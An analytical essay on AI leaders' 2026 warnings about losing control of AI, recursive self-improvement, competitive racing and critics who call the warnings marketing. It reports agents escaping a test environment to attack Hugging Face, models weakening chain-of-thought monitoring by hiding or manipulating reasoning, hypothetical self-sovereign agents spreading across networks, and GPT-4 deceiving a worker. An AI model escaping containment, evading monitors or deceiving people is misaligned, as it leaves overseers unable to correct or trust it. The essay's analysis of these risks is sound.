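Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident shows that existing agents can attack targets nobody chose for them, and that a test environment may not contain them. Amodei's forecast also depends on capabilities growing very quickly and defences failing to keep up.

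He also declined to blame OpenAI alone for the incident, because Anthropic had had similar, less serious ones. According to Infobae, he attributed these partly to faulty training environments that Anthropic had not properly filtered out.

### The argument for loss of control

The leaders rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are speeding up AI research.
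2. The gains compound, because each better system does more of the work on the next.
3. AI systems become more capable faster than people learn to check them.
4. Competition prevents any one company from stopping.
5. People may therefore lose control of AI.

The companies have gathered evidence on the first premise, though mostly by their own methods. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several of its teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved those problems. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed agents very little high-level planning, Fortune (2026) reported. The number of experiments may also grow faster than the number of discoveries.

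Leaders disagree about how much AI's help in building new AI matters so far. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, "driven primarily by" its growing ability to build the next generation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also described a steep acceleration in 2026, but he credited it mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and less to automation. The two companies may have had different experiences, but the smaller effect Pachocki sees in OpenAI's data is a reason not to cite Amodei alone for the claim that self-improvement already drives progress.

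The second premise is a conjecture. Based on internal results, Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. His most specific argument comes from mathematics, where OpenAI had given its models unsolved problems for more than a year before a new model suddenly began producing important results. He thinks the same could happen in research on how to train models, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers there have overlooked simple ideas for years.

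Pachocki concedes that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. This seriously limits the comparison, since a mathematician can check a proof without a large computer, while a new training method may need an expensive trial. His argument makes a burst of discoveries plausible, but it does not show that each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement on average, which a runaway requires.

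The third premise has some support from measurements. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company rewards the model for good results but tries not to reward or punish the written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's evaluations show that it can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any of it down. His essay gives no figures for the decline, so outsiders cannot judge how fast it is.

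However, Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models usually follow users' intentions more closely, although their lapses can do more damage. Behaviour can improve while monitoring gets worse, in which case a company would see fewer faults but have less reason to trust its observations.

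Leaders and staff agree most about the fourth premise. Coxon described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because its staff believe no rival would be as careful. Marks blamed both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he was not saying the field should greatly accelerate such research.

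The fourth premise is plausible as a claim about stopping altogether, but companies evidently can slow down a little by themselves. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody knows how long a company could wait before it fell behind its competitors.

The leaders conclude that people may lose control of AI, and the probabilities given for this are personal judgments. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is close to the result of a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked machine-learning researchers about extinction or similarly severe outcomes. According to Nolan, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

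A weaker version of the conclusion does not need the first two premises, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment while people still directed most AI research. Recursive self-improvement would make the problem more urgent by leaving people less time to correct their mistakes. It could also help if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring but doubts this will happen fast enough, and much of the argument depends on whether he is right.

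Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described two other ways of losing control. In one, "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. The other appears in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture in which Ball gives his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people. If human managers only slow the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. If this happened throughout the economy, people could lose control without any AI escaping, through a series of sensible business decisions that better monitoring of each model would not prevent.

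### Misuse, jobs and concentrated power

The leaders also warned about dangers that would remain even if AI systems always obeyed, such as misuse, and the remedies sometimes conflict. In January Amodei said he feared that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI against their own people and others. He argued that America should not sell China advanced chips, because China was several years behind in mass-producing them. He also wanted laws to protect civil liberties in democracies, and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

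Pachocki worried about engineered pathogens and about agents that people deliberately train to do harm. He thought such an agent might go beyond what its operator intended, so that misuse turned into loss of control. He called the need for defences against misuse the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly. But the danger of losing control is a reason to wait. He acknowledged this conflict and wrote that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness.

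Job losses are a separate concern, because even an obedient system can replace workers. In June Amodei published a long essay on regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The essay's proposals included wage insurance, tax credits for employers who keep their staff, and long-term income support (ypyl, 2026, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*). OpenAI had already warned in November 2025 that the economic transition might be very difficult and that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change (Rediff, 2025).

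Altman's most persistent theme in 2026 was concentrated power. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) presented the future as a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Pachocki explained that this might happen because work that once took thousands of experts could soon need only a few people and a large computer, so a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. OpenAI is itself one of the few companies that could end up with such power. Its leaders say they want to distribute the technology broadly, but OpenAI would still control the models.

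### What each leader asks for

The first step of Amodei's three-step September plan was for each frontier company to admit outside evaluators, such as staff of the research group METR, and give them access similar to that of employees. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, according to Infobae.

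In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need the American government to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In the third step, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He thought such a limit was just on the edge of what is possible.

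He had considered a pause pointless in 2023, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to make AI safe, he wrote, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the relevant faults, so researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he changed his mind for convenience, but his company was behind in 2023 and ahead in 2026, so the argument might also have suited its interests.

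In his November sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on choices by developers and societies. He proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists them:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
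- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match.

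The waiting period addresses the second premise of the argument. If each new generation depended on help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, no matter how quickly the AI worked. The wait would slow progress less if companies could make large gains without that help, as Pachocki says OpenAI mostly did in 2026. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

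Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In OpenAI's 2023 essay on governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had suggested an agreed limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. That was closer to Amodei's speed limit than to Altman and Brockman's 2026 proposal. Amodei wants to control how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman also want society to decide how capable it should become.

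They suggested perplexity as part of the yardstick. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then check how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the usual formula is:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(correct next token)

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its latest models. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means that the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely tokens. The model that began solving hard mathematical problems scored 0.76, which is equivalent to about 2.1 tokens.

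Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on how to test such models before anyone uses one. He also wants them to agree on a first common limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete goal, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. He came closer than any other leader to giving a number for the limit, though he did not say that it should be 0.70.

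Pachocki lists several serious weaknesses of perplexity as a basis for regulation. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot use to test a rival's model. Nobody knows how low a score can go, and small improvements near the minimum may bring large gains in ability. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score.

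In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the limit would have to rely heavily on those evaluations. Perplexity does have one advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit, because it also reflects gains from using the same computers more efficiently.

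Like Altman and Brockman, Amodei has not said where the first threshold should be. Their proposals are still more specific than that of Wang, who wanted companies to take "meaningfully different actions" from the default path but did not describe them. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, which none of these leaders supports. Amodei wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

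### From a gentle singularity to limits

Altman had sounded very different in June 2025, in an essay on his personal blog called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He already saw an early form of self-improvement in the way AI helped researchers build better AI. But he expected people to experience the singularity gradually, as each new marvel became routine, and thought that in the 2030s they would still love their families and swim in lakes. This was closer to the smooth progress Ray Kurzweil predicted than to the unpredictable future Vernor Vinge described.

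The essay did contain a warning. Altman wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without anyone having too much of it. By November 2026, his main reason for wanting limits was that even an aligned system might be too intelligent for people to control, which he had not suggested in the essay. He admitted that supporting limits was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" and wrote that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

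In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that would serve people, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported. Around the same time he said in a podcast interview that the industry should treat autonomous superintelligence as an "anti-goal", because it would be very hard to contain or to align with human values.

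Suleyman objected to systems that set their own goals and improve themselves. Altman and Brockman's limit would also cover a system without its own goals if it were too far beyond human understanding. Suleyman's rule would let Microsoft build extremely capable AI for medicine, for example, as long as people kept control of it. But someone would still have to check that people were in control, and Pachocki's evidence suggests that checking becomes harder as models become more capable.

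## The view that the leaders mean it and competition keeps them building

The most charitable account is that these leaders believe their own warnings and keep building because their rivals would build anyway. The best evidence of their belief comes from before they had AI products to promote, and from their private messages.

### What they said before they had a product

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. His post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He feared a machine that was indifferent to people, rather than evil. Almost any goal could make use of resources that people need, so a machine might wipe people out while pursuing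 its goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also thought that progress might look slow and then "go vertical" once software could improve itself. The post already contains much of what OpenAI's leaders argued in 2026.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the American government and all others to regulate AI. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, he suggested, the law could require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person intervene before each new round of self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that such rules would prevent anything except accidental errors. He accepted that superhuman AI might solve many of humanity's problems, but wrote that this was "not the default case".

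Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts and singled out Dario Amodei. In 2016, several years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems. The paper is good evidence that he has long worried about unreliable AI, but weaker evidence that he feared extinction, since a researcher can study accidents for ordinary engineering reasons.

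Altman had a smaller commercial interest in AI in 2015 than he does now, but he did have one. In June of that year he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reported that he also said he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research, and that if he were President Obama he might commit $100bn to such research. An investor in AI safety would gain if the government took that advice. Warning about AI had also become fashionable among technology leaders by then, as the title of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests.

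These incentives are small compared with those of running OpenAI. The posts appeared more than seven years before ChatGPT, so Altman cannot have invented the danger to promote the product, though he could still have enjoyed the attention.

### The founders' private emails

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' early emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a successful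 start-up.

In his post that March, Altman had dismissed the worry that regulation would give another country the lead, because American companies were so far ahead. By May he was proposing to enter the race himself. He made the argument from competition in private, before he had a laboratory to defend, which suggests that he did not invent it later as an excuse. But he made it while proposing a project that he would help to run.

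Musk was afraid of DeepMind in particular. In 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, according to Tom's Hardware. His OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later told him that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they did not want to give Musk a structure that would let him become a dictator himself. These statements were not meant for customers or regulators, so they are hard to dismiss as marketing.

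Private messages can be self-serving too. Altman was asking for help from a rich man who already distrusted Google, so appealing to that distrust was likely to work. The founders also had ordinary commercial quarrels. Transformer quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and Musk's complaint that the proposed terms of a deal with Microsoft made him feel nauseous. It is often impossible to separate the fear of AI from the wish to beat Google in such messages.

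Altman's co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, who worked with him every day, were unsure of his motives. They wrote to him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. A few emails are therefore unlikely to settle the question for outsiders.

The published emails were also selected by opponents in a lawsuit. In one from November 2015, which OpenAI published, Musk says that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better than a non-profit alone. The emails do not show what Amodei or Hassabis believed, or establish what Altman believes now. Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction, so either his views or his sense of what to say in public had changed since 2015.

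Conversations among staff are another kind of private evidence. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer at Google DeepMind, spent three weeks in autumn 2025 visiting the company's offices and asking colleagues what they thought of AI's dangers. In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, O'Callahan (2025) wrote that most of them thought they were moving quickly towards AGI, and that they generally doubted it would do more good than harm. They felt AGI was inevitable, and told him that "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better".

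None of O'Callahan's colleagues raised the subject unless he did. If the company had wanted its staff to spread alarm for commercial reasons, they would presumably have been less reluctant to discuss it. But the colleagues he spoke to were neither leaders nor a random sample. He had one chance to discuss it with a senior executive and, by his own account, was too much of a coward to take it.

O'Callahan also asked whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat. Some colleagues said they would resign if it did. He found it interesting that this was a clearer limit for them than a threat to human existence. People, including chief executives, can evidently hold an alarming belief sincerely without acting on it much.

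### Two versions of the race

If the leaders are sincere, competition has to explain why they keep building. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The tables use illustrative numbers to show how good each outcome is for a company, and higher numbers are better.

An ordinary race, in which the winner takes most of the benefit, might look like this:

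| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. So both companies race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a name that both O'Callahan and Alberto use for the competition in AI.

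Trust does not solve an ordinary race, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would slow. The companies need an outside authority that can punish racing, and with these numbers the penalty must exceed 1 point. A 2-point penalty, for example, would reduce the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 for slowing.

The leaders' warnings imply a different table. If racing may cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the company that wins, then winning is worth much less. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, described this danger when he called the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the faster the companies race, the less likely it is that anyone will solve alignment in time. With a shared catastrophe, the numbers might be:

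| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, with 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both could settle into slowing or both into racing, and neither would gain by changing course alone.

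A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. Call that probability *p*. On average, A can expect:

- 3*p* if it slows, because it gets 3 when B slows and nothing when B races;
- 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, if it races.

Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, or when *p* is greater than one half. So a company that truly fears the catastrophe will still race if it thinks its rival probably will. Distrust of the other company, which OpenAI's founders had from the start, is enough to make leaders race even if they aren't greedy or dishonest.

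This is why verification matters so much to leaders who believe in a shared catastrophe. They would already prefer to slow down together, but they lack assurance that their rivals would slow down too. Inspections can provide it by raising *p*, and can also reduce the harm of being deceived. If A could discover quickly that B was racing, and start racing again in time to get 0.8 instead of 0, slowing would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one sixth. The embedded evaluators and capability tests proposed in 2026 could do both if rivals believed the results.

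In practice, verification is difficult. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton thought that only global regulation could manage the race, but that such regulation might be impossible because nobody could know what companies were working on behind closed doors, PC Gamer reported. The problem also gets harder with more companies. Suppose a company has five rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, and one company racing is enough to cause the harm. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five slow down is only about 59%. If each is 80% likely to slow down, the chance falls to 33%, and the worried company races.

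A leader who thinks the danger is small faces the ordinary race, even if everyone else faces the shared catastrophe. He will race even when he is sure the others are slowing, and they will race because they expect him to. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not join Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's call to slow down. Zuckerberg thought each laboratory had the responsibility and the incentives to set its own pace. Inspections alone would not slow a company that held this view, so an agreement would also need penalties.

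The policy researchers Sharma and Monalisa observe that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. They ask why companies that compete for capital should decide how fast to go. Both tables count only what the companies gain and lose, although everyone else would share in a catastrophe and has no choice to make in either game. Competition may explain why a company races, but that does not make racing acceptable to the people it endangers.

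### The argument for staying

The argument for building powerful AI despite believing it is dangerous depends on the assumptions that somebody will build it anyway and that it matters who does. A careful leading company can set an example that others feel pressure to follow, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Its safety researchers can study the most capable models, where new faults are likely to appear first. Its views on legislation also carry more weight because it can describe from experience what a rule would require.

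Alberto thinks that worried employees at AI companies hold back their enthusiastic colleagues, and that AI development would speed up if the worried ones left. If he is right, a wave of resignations would make the companies more dangerous, at least for a time.

But a careful company has to stay at the front to have this influence, and every model it releases to stay there puts pressure on its rivals. Its presence helps only if it restrains the others more than it speeds them up. That is hard to measure, and the company's leaders are poorly placed to judge it because their jobs and much of their wealth depend on the answer.

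Influence from inside can also be small. In 2026 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he made his case to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch, offered a framework that nobody evaluated, and tried writing to the chief executive. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in, but it signed, and Turner left.

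His account is one side of a dispute about military use, and he was not a leader with the power to decide. People also hear more about failures like his than about successes, because an employee who persuades a manager to delay a release has little reason to publish an essay about it. Still, his account suggests that an employee's access to powerful people is a poor measure of his influence over them.

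### The argument for leaving

The case against taking part is clearest when someone starts a new company, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did. Founders may intend to make the race safer, but they add a competitor to it whether or not they succeed. DeepMind's attempt to outbid OpenAI for OpenAI's recruits was an early sign that new entrants intensify competition.

In December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* pointed out another problem with the founders' plan to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible so that no single group could control it. Wide distribution is a sensible answer to the fear of a dictator, but it makes accidents more likely. The post compared the plan to preventing a monopoly on nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for a cheap bomb, which would usually blow up a hemisphere if its builder made a mistake.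 Altman's posts earlier that year had been largely about a machine that does harm nobody intended.

The claim that someone else would do it can be a fair prediction, but it does not justify taking part. Imagine ten companies that could each build a dangerous system. Each can truthfully say that the system would still exist if it withdrew, even though nobody would build it if all ten withdrew. If the claim excuses one company, it excuses all of them, and then nobody is responsible for something that ten companies did on purpose. Each company that takes part also helps make the claim true for the other nine.

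### Robert O'Callahan's decision

O'Callahan had considered all this for some time before he resigned. He is best known among programmers for rr, a debugging tool he developed at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and he joined Google in 2022. In his account of the 2025 trip, he wrote that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed because his work was far removed from making AI more capable, and he encouraged colleagues to push for strong national and international regulation.

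As a Christian, he thought God would judge people for their own part in speeding up AI, so saying that others would have done it was not much of a defence. The point does not depend on his religion, because many people would refuse to help with something they thought wrong even if their refusal changed nothing, as Norbert Wiener did when he withheld his paper.

On 25 September 2026, about ten months after that post, O'Callahan resigned. His team was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. According to Financial Express, he found it "practically impossible" to move to another project at Google that would not speed AI up. He said he wanted to leave Google before a long-planned backpacking trip, and that the timing had nothing to do with other recent resignations, such as Jacob Coxon's.

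Infobae quotes him as saying that millions of people contribute to accelerating AI, so slowing his own work would have a minimal effect. The effect would not be zero, he said, because some of his skills are uncommon. He had considered trying to influence events from inside Google DeepMind, but the effect did not seem significant, and he could also influence them from outside.

The direct effect of one resignation might be small. As a rough calculation, if a million people contributed equally to ten years of progress, one departure would delay it by about five minutes. If O'Callahan's skills let him contribute as much as a hundred of the others, the delay would be nearly nine hours. Google might also replace him, which would shorten the delay. A resignation can have a larger effect by persuading other people. Coxon, for example, called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia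 Inquirer (2026) reported.

凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese report of his departure, quotes him as saying that the risk of catastrophe was real but uncertain, and that this was alarming in itself. He also thought the people inside technology companies who warned about AI were sincere. He had seen no hard evidence that anyone was exaggerating the risk to raise a share price or to shut out competitors through regulation. His opinion carries some weight because he no longer had an employer to protect. But he worked on tools for designing chips, so he may not have seen how executives planned their public statements.

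O'Callahan's reasoning fits his own job better than a chief executive's. A programmer on a chip team has little chance to shape a company's safety policy, so he gives up little influence by leaving. A chief executive can slow a whole company while he stays, and his successor may be less careful. He therefore has a better reason to stay than O'Callahan had, as long as he uses that power.

Leaving the race completely is also hard. O'Callahan wanted his future work to be "unambiguously pro-human", and one of his plans was to study whether better debugging tools could make AI agents more effective at fixing code. Such tools could also help AI companies.

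### What would count against the leaders

Any leader can blame his rivals for the pace, whether or not he means his warnings, so the explanation is only useful if some conduct would count against it. Asking for a binding agreement is a weak test, because companies in an ordinary race would also prefer the 3 points each gets under an agreement to the 2 each gets from racing. The strongest evidence against the explanation would be a company that kept racing after inspectors had confirmed that all its serious rivals had slowed down. A leader who believed in a shared catastrophe would have no reason to do that, and he could no longer say he was unsure whether his rivals had slowed down.

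A leader can promise to slow down if his rivals do, and specify which rivals, by how much, and who would check. This promise is easy to make if he expects the conditions never to be met, but it limits the excuses he can make later. Refusing to make it would be a reason to doubt him. So would resisting inspection of his own company, because he would be denying his rivals the assurance he says he needs from them.

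Opposition to a law that binds every company equally is more ambiguous. A sincere leader could object to a particular bill because it is badly written. He would be harder to believe if he opposed one bill after another and never supported a workable alternative. Amodei has said that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, so he can hardly object when people ask whether those incentives affect Anthropic's position on a bill.

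Competition is also a better excuse for some decisions than for others. A company that is barely ahead may lose its position if it waits three months. But if a company has a long lead, it can use some of that time for safety work, so competition doesn't explain a decision to keep going just as fast. Competition also doesn't prevent a company from reporting its accidents honestly or letting its employees speak in public about the risks.

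Altman proposed rules for AI in 2015, when he had no AI company for them to restrict. His response to similar rules for OpenAI is therefore another fair test of whether he meant what he proposed.

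## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Sam Altman proposed strict rules for AI in 2015, but his support for rules that would bind OpenAI has been uneven. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. When California's legislature considered a milder safety bill in 2024, OpenAI opposed it. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would damage America's lead. Many critics conclude that AI executives talk about danger when doing so benefits them.

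These critics make three claims, often without separating them. The first is that fear advertises how powerful a product is, the second is that fear brings rules that protect the leading companies from competition, and the third is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. Each claim needs its own evidence. It is also hard to believe that companies spread fear both to get regulation and to avoid it, unless the critic explains which rules the companies want and which they hope to escape.

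### Fear as advertising

The argument that warnings help sell AI is older than the warnings of 2026. In the week of the pause letter, *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) claimed that the start-ups selling AI wanted people to fear it.

Critics now often call such warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining mainly about critics outside the industry. If a company boasts that its advertisements can make people buy anything, for example, a critic who warns that the company controls people's minds has accepted the boast. If the advertisements barely work, the critic has misled the public and helped the company sell them. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will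 Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to social media and biogenetics as well as AI.

Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin essay, applied the word to people inside AI companies. He did not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believed their warnings, but he objected to how people who fear AI talk about a model's goals. Researchers can often predict what a model will do by describing it as if it wanted something. Seymour thinks they go wrong when they treat this description as a real cause inside the machine that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. He thinks this mistake makes the technology seem to deserve enormous investment, and makes the supposed danger a reason for careful people to build it before careless ones do.

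Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's argument that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were programs doing what OpenAI had set them up to do, with tools attached and safety restrictions loosened. He is right that OpenAI had set them up to attack computers, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and people can lose control of a program whether or not it has wishes.

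His other example was OpenAI's claim that thousands of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Seymour objected that OpenAI had built on the results of two mathematicians, that the work had not been peer reviewed, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considered the problem unsolved. If OpenAI was exaggerating, it did so without frightening anyone, so it does not need fear to make its technology look powerful.

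Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made a more directly commercial argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not", and joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some emails. He argued that AI companies need a great deal of capital, and that investors have to believe they are paying for something extraordinarily powerful.

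Others made similar arguments in 2026. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) claimed that stories of escaping agents win publicity and impress investors, and that the companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat. A BBC feature, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

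These writers explain how fear could help to sell AI, but they offer little evidence that a company has used it for that purpose. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives a more concrete example from GPT-4's system card, where OpenAI described the model's testing and faults. In OpenAI's account, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and so persuaded a human worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. According to Quanta, OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped the model do this.

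Quanta suggests that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". Readers can check an omission like this, so it is better evidence than a general claim that fear sells. It shows that OpenAI made the model sound more independent than it was, but not why it did so. Quanta also says that companies publish their system cards voluntarily, which is no longer entirely true because California has required developers of the largest models to publish reports on those models since January 2026.

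### Do other AI companies sell fear?

Several other leaders with AI to sell have played down its dangers, though they would presumably stress them if fear were a good way to sell it. Asianet Newsable reported that in September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected a broad slowdown and called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one". In 2023 he told The New Yorker that how AI works was no different from how microwaves work. Mark Zuckerberg also opposed a slowdown and thought that competition and legal liability already made companies careful enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and in 2018 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

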